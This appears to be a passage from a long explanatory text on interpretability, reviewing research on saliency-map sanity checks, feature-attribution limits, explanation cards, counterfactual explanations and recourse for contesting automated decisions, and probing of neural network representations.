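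One way around this is to delete the supposedly important features from the training data too, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs. The retrained model has then seen grey blocks during training. But it is a different model, and it may have learned to use features that the original ignored. Krishna and colleagues add that people who need explanations often cannot retrain the model because they have no access to it.

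### Randomising the weights

A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that there was no real pattern to learn, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

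Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, the finer map that had brought out the stripes of the "tiger cat", also failed.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so people may find such a map plausible whatever the network is doing.

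The bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several of the model's layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values had broken down almost immediately. They concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge heatmaps.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is true to the model, because the map only has to change when the weights change. A method that drew meaningless dots in positions calculated from the weights would pass.

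Later work also made failure less conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task. When pictures contained more than one object but only one determined the label, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, gave clearly different maps for a random network, and passed the check. An ordinary photograph of one bird probably contains little else for a map to highlight, whether or not the network is trained. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation, but also that results can depend on how the tester randomises the weights.

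Researchers still use the test, and sometimes draw stronger conclusions than it justifies. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds that the maps change a lot, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also check an explanation against a known answer by training a model to rely on a feature they chose. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in the youngest age group, then trained a network to sort X-rays by age, so that it could recognise the youngest group by the tag. To confirm that it did, they added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed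 in other groups. They counted a model as relying on the tag if this moved more than 85% of those X-rays to the youngest group, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and dog photographs, and with two other shortcuts, a striped pattern and a blurred background. If a model relied on the tag, a faithful heatmap of a tagged X-ray should highlight only the tag.

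All four heatmap methods did this fairly well for the tag and the stripes but poorly for the blur. They also often highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, so a developer could easily conclude that a sound model was relying on the tag.

The shortcut is harder to detect for a developer who doesn't know about the tag, because most of the X-rays they look at may not have one, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't there. On X-rays without the tag, the researchers found no conclusive sign of the shortcut. A similarity score did show a difference between the heatmaps of the two kinds of model, but it can't show whether a person would notice anything wrong.

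They therefore asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one group learned in advance that the model might be using a shortcut. These are the median ratings of models that did use one:

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
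| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as "tag" | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but only participants who had been warned and shown concept scores rejected the models. Someone has to think of the concept "tag" before a method can score it.

This helps explain why heatmaps worked so well on the horse watermark and the snow behind the wolves. Both were visible in the pictures people examined.

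Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the measures in this study. In a simple task with hearts and ovals, random noise used in place of a heatmap scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct explanation, while an ideal heatmap scored 1.000. They proposed training a second classifier to detect from the explanations alone whether a model uses a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for the final test.

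With heatmaps, the second classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. So the heatmaps contained information that people often could not see. But the second classifier had been trained on 70 models with exactly the shortcut it had to detect. A hospital that does not know about a shortcut has no such models to train on, so it can't yet use this method to find one.

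### Methods that disagree, and tests that disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same output and hope that they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they often ran into disagreements. Most counted it as a disagreement if two methods listed different top features, ranked the top features differently or gave a feature opposite signs. One participant had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Most were not worried about different numbers, since the methods measure different things.

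The researchers turned these complaints into measures. One is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five features that share three score 0.6. They compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different kinds of model and data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

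Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as SHAP does when the comparison claimant changes. Agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because both methods can share a fault. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, which lets developers adjust how much the methods disagree. This changes the model, so it can't show which method was right about the original. A party with an interest in the outcome can shape a post hoc explanation, which makes independent checks more important.

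The tests for settling such disputes also conflict, as the examples of the late form and the change of address showed. Shanklin and colleagues compared eight tests and found that they differ in which reading of an explanation they check, which altered inputs they use, and how they combine the results. For example, "the late form" could mean that the score depended on the late form, or that the late form was enough for a high score. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness does not settle which meaning is intended, so the choice of test has to depend on how people will use the explanation.

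They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons given in a credit refusal, which ranks them by a version of the Shapley value. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries.

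But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors instead by the effect of changing each one alone would wrongly omit both the late form and the late payslip, because correcting only one of them changes nothing.

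Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the notices favours comparing a refused applicant with someone close to the pass mark, but they offer no rule that handles both cases. They want anyone who reports a faithfulness score to state and justify the choices behind it, which would at least let an auditor see why two lenders with the same model had reached different scores.

### What an attribution can't establish

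Even perfectly calculated explanations have limits. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the features' contributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average comparison score. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own.

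Take two invented lending models that use only income, in thousands of euros:

| Income | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model 1 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Score in model 2 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

An applicant who earns 30 scores 50 in both models, and someone who earns nothing scores 20. Because income is the only feature and the method is complete, income must contribute the full difference of 30 points in both. But a raise to 40 would increase the applicant's score in model 1 and reduce it in model 2. The applicant cannot tell from the contribution of +30 which model the lender uses.

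Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Pick any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising or falling. If the possible models are flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are, then for any attribution there is a model of each kind that receives it. For any rule that someone might use to read the attribution, this gives

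specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where each measure is the lowest that the rule achieves on any of the possible models. A coin flip has a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on real networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the score, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result is less worrying because each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know what one pixel does.

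Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly. An applicant who wants to know the effect of a raise needs the lender to enter the higher income and run the model again. More general questions take more runs. Assuming a limit on how fast the model's output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that respond to a watermark covering ten pixels, with no false alarms. That would be a lot of runs to do by hand, but a computer can often do them easily.

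### When an explanation carries information

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* analyses what a reader can learn about the model's behaviour in other cases from an explanation of one decision. The reader starts with a set of models that the lender might be using. The score rules out every model that would have given a different score. An explanation is *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one more model. It is *informative* if it also narrows down the possible outputs on a large enough random sample of other cases, at least some of the time.

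Suppose the applicant knows that the score is 50 at an income of 30 thousand and is rising there by 1 point per thousand. If the model must be a straight line, the score at 40 thousand has to be 60. But if the line can have wiggles too small to see on a graph, the slope at 30 thousand could belong to a wiggle, and the line as a whole could be falling. The same explanation therefore lets the applicant predict the score at 40 thousand in the first case but not in the second.

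The paper proves similar results for several methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | A function whose slope is limited and can't change quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Some case with a different decision | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

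The *closest* case with a different decision is informative even for very deep trees, because every closer case must get the original decision. But practical search methods are not guaranteed to find it. Collecting more explanations does not help either, because where the table lists one explanation as uninformative, any finite number of them is also uninformative.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model without being informative. For example, a claimant learns nothing from being told, "Your score is 75 because the model gave you 75."

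These results use a strict standard for learning about a model, because they take into account every model that remains possible, however unlikely. The paper leaves probabilistic arguments to future work. A developer with good evidence that a model's output changes gradually with its inputs can learn something from its gradients. A claimant who receives a letter has no such evidence, so the theorems seem most relevant to the people who know least about the model. They also cover only tabular data, not images or text.

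### Explanation Cards

A provider could supply the missing knowledge along with the explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the informativeness theorems, propose this in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. A card gives the ordinary explanation, the range of cases in which it holds, and what the reader may conclude from it.

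One of their cards is for a refused loan applicant whom the lender advises to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice still holds if the applicant saves more, but only if they do not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans do not affect the advice, but a new job or another dependant might. Without the card, the applicant would have to guess all of this and could spend months following advice that was no longer valid.

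The benefits office could write such a card for the claimant with 75 points under its original formula. It could add that an on-time report would have kept the score below 50 whatever else was in the file, and that a late report leads to an investigation only if the claimant has also moved recently. The office can be certain of both because it has only eight possible claims to check. The loan card was also fairly easy to get right, because its model was a decision tree. Finding reliable limits for a large neural network would probably be much harder.

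Their second card is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, age has a SHAP value of −0.22, and older patients have higher values. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. Günther and colleagues show a case in which older patients have higher SHAP values for age, but the patient's predicted risk goes down with age, because changing the age also changes the contributions of the other features.

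The card therefore plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and adds two dotted lines. To draw them, the provider changes each patient's age, keeps everything else the same, and records the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the lines are close together, the SHAP values are a reasonable guide to how age affects the prediction. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the SHAP values for this purpose.

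The cards fix one of the problems that the theorems reveal. Günther and colleagues prove that an explanation becomes informative once the provider guarantees that it is stable over a region of similar cases. For SHAP values, the guarantee must also set tight enough limits on how much they vary. The region may still be too small to be useful, and although the card can show this, it can't improve the explanation. The reader also has to trust the provider's calculations. Each explanation method and audience needs its own card design, and the SHAP card is rather technical. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings.

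The dotted lines may be the most useful part of the doctor's card. They come from running the model again with different ages, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A doctor who wants to know how age affects the prediction could read those lines and ignore the SHAP values.

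## Do counterfactual explanations help a person contest a decision?

To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program alters a person's data until the model gives a different output, then reports what it altered. A doctor does a similar experiment when she runs a model again with a different age to see how age affects the prediction. The Court of Justice suggested that such an explanation might be enough for CK, the customer who was refused a phone contract.

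### Searching for the nearest different outcome

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations give counterfactual explanations for every automated decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have granted the loan at £45,000. The bank does not have to explain how its model works, and it reveals little of its formula. They expected these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and change the next one.

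The search tries to reach the desired output while changing as little as possible:

minimise over x′:  λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's data, x′ an altered version of it, f the model, y′ the output the person wanted, and d the distance between x and x′. The first term is large when the model's output for x′ is far from y′. The program repeats the search with increasing values of λ, which give the first term more weight, until the output is close enough to y′.

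Someone has to choose d, because the data do not settle whether £5,000 of income is a bigger change than a year in a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest this as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ on feature k. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the feature varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

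The choice of distance measure can greatly change the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student, with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, got a below-average prediction. The nearest counterfactual under an ordinary unscaled distance gave this student a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible. Under the scaled distance, the nearest counterfactual kept the grade average the same and raised the exam score to 34.9.

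The scaled version also changed the race of both Black students in the example to white and left the three white students' race unchanged. This is evidence that the network's predictions for the two Black students depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it includes only some of the facts the decision depended on.

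### Two true explanations for one claimant

Changing one fact at a time about the benefits claimant with 75 points gives these scores, against the threshold of 50:

| Changed fact | New score | Would the office investigate? |
|---|---|---|
| Has not moved | 25 | No |
| Reported on time | 35 | No |
| Does not share an account | 70 | Yes |

So the office could truthfully write either "if you had not moved" or "if you had reported on time". To send only the nearest counterfactual, it would have to decide which change is smaller. The suggested formula doesn't help because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero for a yes-or-no fact unless claimants split evenly between yes and no.

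If the claimant had reported on time but the office had logged the wrong date, only the letter about the late report would reveal the mistake. The letter about the move would be short and faithful to the formula, but the claimant would learn nothing about the error from it. An office that chose a distance measure for convenience would also be choosing, unintentionally, which of its own errors claimants could discover.

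Neither letter mentions the shared account, because its 5 points are never enough to move anyone across the threshold. A claimant who thinks the office should not count the shared account would not learn from a counterfactual that it does.

### Revoking this decision or improving the next one

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) think that other writers have conflated three purposes of explanation. Justification concerns the use of the model as a whole, including whether it is reliable and fair enough to deploy. Experts have to establish that, and the organisation bears the burden of proof. Recourse concerns a future decision about one person, and contestability concerns a past one.

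To contest a decision, a person needs enough information to trigger a review, though not necessarily enough to win it. This information need not be an explanation, and a statement that the model was very uncertain about the case might be enough.

Recourse usually assumes that the two sides are cooperating, and that the applicant accepts the refusal and wants to know how to do better. Someone who contests a decision suspects an error and has to find it, though the organisation may prefer that nobody does. Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that the decision is fully automated. Where a caseworker acts on the score, a claimant might also have to contest how the caseworker used it.

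### Which errors can a counterfactual expose?

Counterfactual explanations are most promising for contesting discrimination. An applicant who learns "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may need nothing more to demand a review. Often the counterfactual points to discrimination less directly. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, scored badly on personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. A counterfactual could show that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that the illness lowered his score and that it had little to do with the job.

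The difficulty is getting the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, whom the model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. If experience is the smaller change, a standard search reports experience. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race too, since the measure of distance is questionable anyway. This seems right, because if the employer may not consider race, it hardly matters that another change was smaller.

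Advice for next time leaves out the features Kenji needs to contest the decision. Useful advice covers things people can change, which excludes most of the features employers are not allowed to use, such as race and age. One counterfactual is therefore unlikely to both give useful advice and help Kenji contest the decision.

Checking each forbidden feature separately can also miss discrimination. A woman who is not white might still be refused an interview if only her race or only her sex were different, but get one if she were a white man. With k yes-or-no features there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to check, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten. Even if every combination were checked, a model that never receives race but uses postcodes in a segregated city would pass. One person's counterfactual also doesn't show how the model treats a group. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect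 large-scale statistics to be better at uncovering systematic bias.

A second kind of error occurs when a generally accurate model is wrong about an unusual person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable for most people. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual lets him argue that the model is wrong about him, if he knows enough medicine to recognize the error.

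Yaojun has good grounds for a review, but the review might end with the same answer. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction might be correct even though the reason for it is bad.

The third case is wrong data. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its outdated figures show too high a debt-to-income ratio. The counterfactual "If your ratio had been below x, we would have approved you" would expose the error, because she can work out her ratio and see that it is already below x. A counterfactual about her savings would not reveal the mistake. Since such errors are more or less random, nobody can design the search for counterfactuals to find them, so Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants to confirm what the bank has on file.

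That is clearly better for a short record, and the benefits office could print all three of its facts in every letter. Wachter and colleagues were considering longer records, in which a person might have to check tens of thousands of items without knowing which ones mattered. With a counterfactual, they would at least know where to start. Aisha's bank may also have used the wrong formula for the ratio, in which case she needs to see the ratio it calculated as well as the figures it used.

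### Questions of one's own

Because the organisation chooses which counterfactual to send, it can choose one that doesn't reveal an error. Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, up to a limit. The claimant could ask, "What if I had reported on time?" and would get a score of 35. If the claimant did report on time, this answer exposes the error, because the score would change only if the office had recorded the report as late.

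The number of questions is limited because someone who could ask as many as they liked might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. The limit also means that people can waste their questions. Huang and Grote compare someone choosing questions to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own life but not which part of it is relevant. They suggest asking about the most plausible errors first, or spreading the questions over different kinds of fact.

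They would also give people a summary of which features usually matter most and, more expensively, a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the model. A case worker might have told Behm to ask about the personality test. But people can only ask how the decision would change if facts the model receives were different. If the hospital's model has no input for thalassaemia, questioning it will not reveal that Yaojun is an exception. The case worker would have to raise that with a doctor.

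Huang and Grote support the proposal with arguments and examples but report no trial. They concede that it costs money, makes trade secrets harder to protect, and may help privileged people game the system. They conclude most firmly that counterfactuals alone are not a cheap solution. The office would also have to keep a copy of the model from the day of the decision, as Wachter and colleagues point out, or the answers would describe a different model.

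### From a different input to something a person can do

A counterfactual such as "if you were three years younger" is useless as advice, but a program can avoid it by leaving age out of the search. A harder problem is that changing one fact usually changes others. In *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), a bank grants a loan if salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

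But suppose that people in the applicant's position save 30% of what they earn. A $10,000 raise to $85,000 then also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The $25,000 raise in the counterfactual was therefore $15,000 more than the applicant needed. The change in a counterfactual can also be too small. If a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill to increase the yield, the paddy also becomes colder, and the predicted yield may not change at all.

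Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the easiest *action*, taking into account how it would affect the person's other features. This requires causal knowledge that lenders seldom have. A follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020), proves that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations linking the features, and instead offers methods that succeed with high probability.

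Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal links between variables, partly so that people could check their own data. They were right to do this for checking data. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's salary, the applicant's savings stay the same, so it makes sense to vary the salary alone.

An action can also change a model's output without improving the condition it predicts. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) describes a hospital that admits untested visitors if a model predicts they do not have Covid. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, but would be just as infectious. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup therefore want recourse to recommend only actions that improve the real condition, such as vaccination. But an explanation for contesting a decision should report the cough, because the model used it.

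### When the advice stops working

A lender may update its model while an applicant is still following the advice. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, retrained models on newer data, data from other places and corrected data, and found that all three kinds of update could invalidate earlier advice. They also argue mathematically that advice asking for smaller changes is more likely to fail, because it takes people only just past the threshold. If the bank above raised its requirement to $230,000, the applicant who had raised their salary to $85,000 would fall short, though a salary of $87,000 would have been enough.

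Later methods build in a margin meant to keep the advice valid if the model changes. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced the first of these methods. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) gives a way to find the least demanding advice that still works after any model change up to a chosen size, for one family of fairly simple models. The margin can still require a lot of extra effort from the applicant, whether or not the model changes.

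The advice itself can cause the model to change. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, describe a company whose model favours job applicants with a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active, many will use tools that fake the activity, and the next version of the model will learn to ignore it. In a simulation based on college grades, they retrained a model on data of which a third came from people who had followed the advice they were given. Acceptance fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals, but did not fall among those whose advice was aimed at real improvement. They had deliberately made superficial changes easier, so a real lender might see a smaller drop.

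Even good advice carries some risk. In one constructed example, the rejected applicants tend to lack independence, which the company can't observe. When they take degrees as advised, a degree becomes a weaker sign of ability. If even a fifth of the data used to retrain the model comes from these applicants, the new model rejects everyone who has a degree. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes designing the model and the advice together so that applicants gain more from real improvement than from gaming the model.

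Advice on how to reach the old pass mark may not help if places are limited. Suppose 100 people apply for 40 places, and 20 of those rejected improve just enough to reach it. Now 60 people are at or above the mark, the 20 newcomers rank last, and all 20 are rejected again. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) found a similar result in experiments on lending and income data, where aiming at the original pass mark barely beat doing nothing. Higher targets worked better but took more effort to reach. When the number of places is fixed, each applicant who succeeds also takes a place from someone else. In one experiment, the program that chose whom to advise recommended action to about 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women.

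### Similar people, opposite advice

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) calls a method *recourse sensitive* if it points towards a change that works whenever one is within the person's reach, and *robust* if its output never jumps when the person's data change slightly. It proves that for some models, even quite simple ones, no method that gives each feature a number can be both. The result covers counterfactuals, which give each feature the amount by which it should change. A counterfactual method that is recourse sensitive may therefore give quite different advice to people in nearly the same position.

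Suppose a model's score is x², and each person can change x by up to 2 and wants to gain at least 1 point. Someone at x = 1 has to increase x, because decreasing it gains nothing. Someone at x = −1 has to decrease it. If the recommended change varies continuously between these two points, it must be zero somewhere, and a person there would be advised to do nothing. Yet everyone between the two points can gain at least 1 point by moving, and at x = 0 either direction works.

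Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem in a website that accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that showed no usable way to fix it, although darkening the background would have made it acceptable.

If they had to give up one property, they would keep recourse and accept the jumps. They also suggest giving people all the directions that work, since a full list can change gradually where a single recommendation has to jump. For the benefits claimant, the full list of single changes is the move and the late report, and only the second exposes a wrongly logged date.

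## What can probing a model's internal representations show?

Feature scores and counterfactuals describe a model in terms of its inputs, so they are little help with a property that isn't itself an input. A dispatch classifier has no input called "accent", but it could still pick up a caller's accent from pronunciation, word choice or transcription errors. The 2019 memo in Seattle warned of bias based on accents. Probing means looking for properties like this in a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.

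### Reading a property from one layer

Take an invented emergency-call model. An auditor who wants to know whether it encodes the caller's accent could proceed like this:

1. Run 4,000 recorded calls through the model and save the activations of one layer, say 256 numbers per call.
2. Have people listen to the calls and label each accent as local or foreign. In this example, half the calls get each label.
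3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the 256 numbers, using 3,000 of the calls. The emergency-call model itself stays the same.
4. Test the probe on the other 1,000 calls, which should come from different callers.

If the probe gets 88% of the test calls right, when guessing would get 50%, accent is readable from that layer. Many probes are linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A poor result from a linear probe shows only that no weighted sum picks out accent well.

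A good result doesn't show that the model *uses* accent. Suppose the layer had only two activations: u, which rises with signs of cardiac arrest, and v, which is 1 for a foreign accent and 0 for a local one. The rest of the model computes:

score = 80u + 0v

A probe could read the accent from v perfectly, but v never affects the score.

This gap matters in medicine. Researchers had trained a probe on the activations of a chest X-ray classifier, found that it could recognise patients' race, and concluded that such models were likely to use race in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, repeated the test on networks that had never been trained on X-rays. These are the probes' AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

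| Network | White patients | Asian patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in X-rays | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe could predict race about as well from the photograph network as from the disease classifier, so the original result was not evidence that the classifier had learned to use race. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. "Perfect" seems too strong, since a linear probe can miss a property that the network encodes nonlinearly.

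Probes may still help auditors decide which models to examine first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained thousands of X-ray models for *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. Among models that screened for healthy patients, those from which a probe could predict age more accurately tended to have larger gaps between age groups in how often they wrongly cleared ill patients (a correlation of 0.82). Yang and colleagues accept that encoding a property does not prove that the model uses it. An auditor who knows the patients' ages can also measure these gaps without a probe.

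### Did the probe do the work?

A powerful probe may learn a task by itself and reveal little about the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this when probing ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They added a control task in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them.

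selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network scored 97.3% on the real task, slightly higher than the linear probe, but it could also learn nearly all the random tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

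*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for being unlike natural language, because "love" must always have the same tag when it can really be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that was the least selective when measured with the control task but the most selective in other tests. The measure also assumes that activations contain nothing about the random tags. This assumption fails if the activations identify the word, because a probe can then use the word to look up its tag.

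Researchers still use selectivity. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property. By that standard, high selectivity in the emergency-call model would show that the layer encodes accent, but not whether accent affects the alerts.

### Removing the property

A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the outputs change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe, deleted the activation directions it relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until the probes did barely better than always guessing the most common label, then ran BERT's final step on the altered activations.

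Deleting anything can do damage, so they also tried deleting the same number of random directions. The last three columns show how often BERT predicted the right word:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Nothing removed | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.50% | 94.12% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
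| Grammatical relation | 76.00% | 94.12% | 7.05% | 12.31% |

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties in BERT and found that probe accuracy did not predict how much a property mattered. A probe could detect where phrases started, but removing that information did no harm. Removing the part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT's final step depended on it. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing them took out 738 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

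The deletion can also remove other properties correlated with the target. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the property's true value again and retraining its last step. For parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 92.68%, so the deletion had removed little else of importance. The test also measures only whether the model uses the property after the chosen layer, and BERT may have used the phrase boundaries earlier.

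The auditor of the emergency-call model could remove accent information from the layer and count the alerts again. If the model then caught more cardiac arrests among callers with foreign accents, and removing random directions had no such effect, the model's use of accent was probably causing some of the missed arrests. An unchanged count would not rule out a problem elsewhere in the system. The software might transcribe those callers badly before the classifier receives their words, and the classifier would then miss arrests without using accent. To find that fault, the service has to compare the share of arrests missed for each accent.

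### How an output responds to a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turn a probe into a measure of influence. To test whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, then train a linear probe to tell their activations apart. The direction at right angles to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the *concept activation vector*, v. For any picture x, the sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is:

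S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

f(x) stands for the picture's activations, h for the zebra score that the network computes from them, and ∇h for how fast the score rises with each activation. With two activations, ∇h = (3, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. A small step towards stripes would therefore raise the score. The method, called TCAV, reports the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive, however large or small S is.

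Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They discard any concept whose results do not differ reliably from 0.5.

TCAV was tested on networks that could recognise a cab from either the picture or a caption printed on it. Its results closely matched which of the two a network relied on. When 50 people tried to work this out from heatmaps, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

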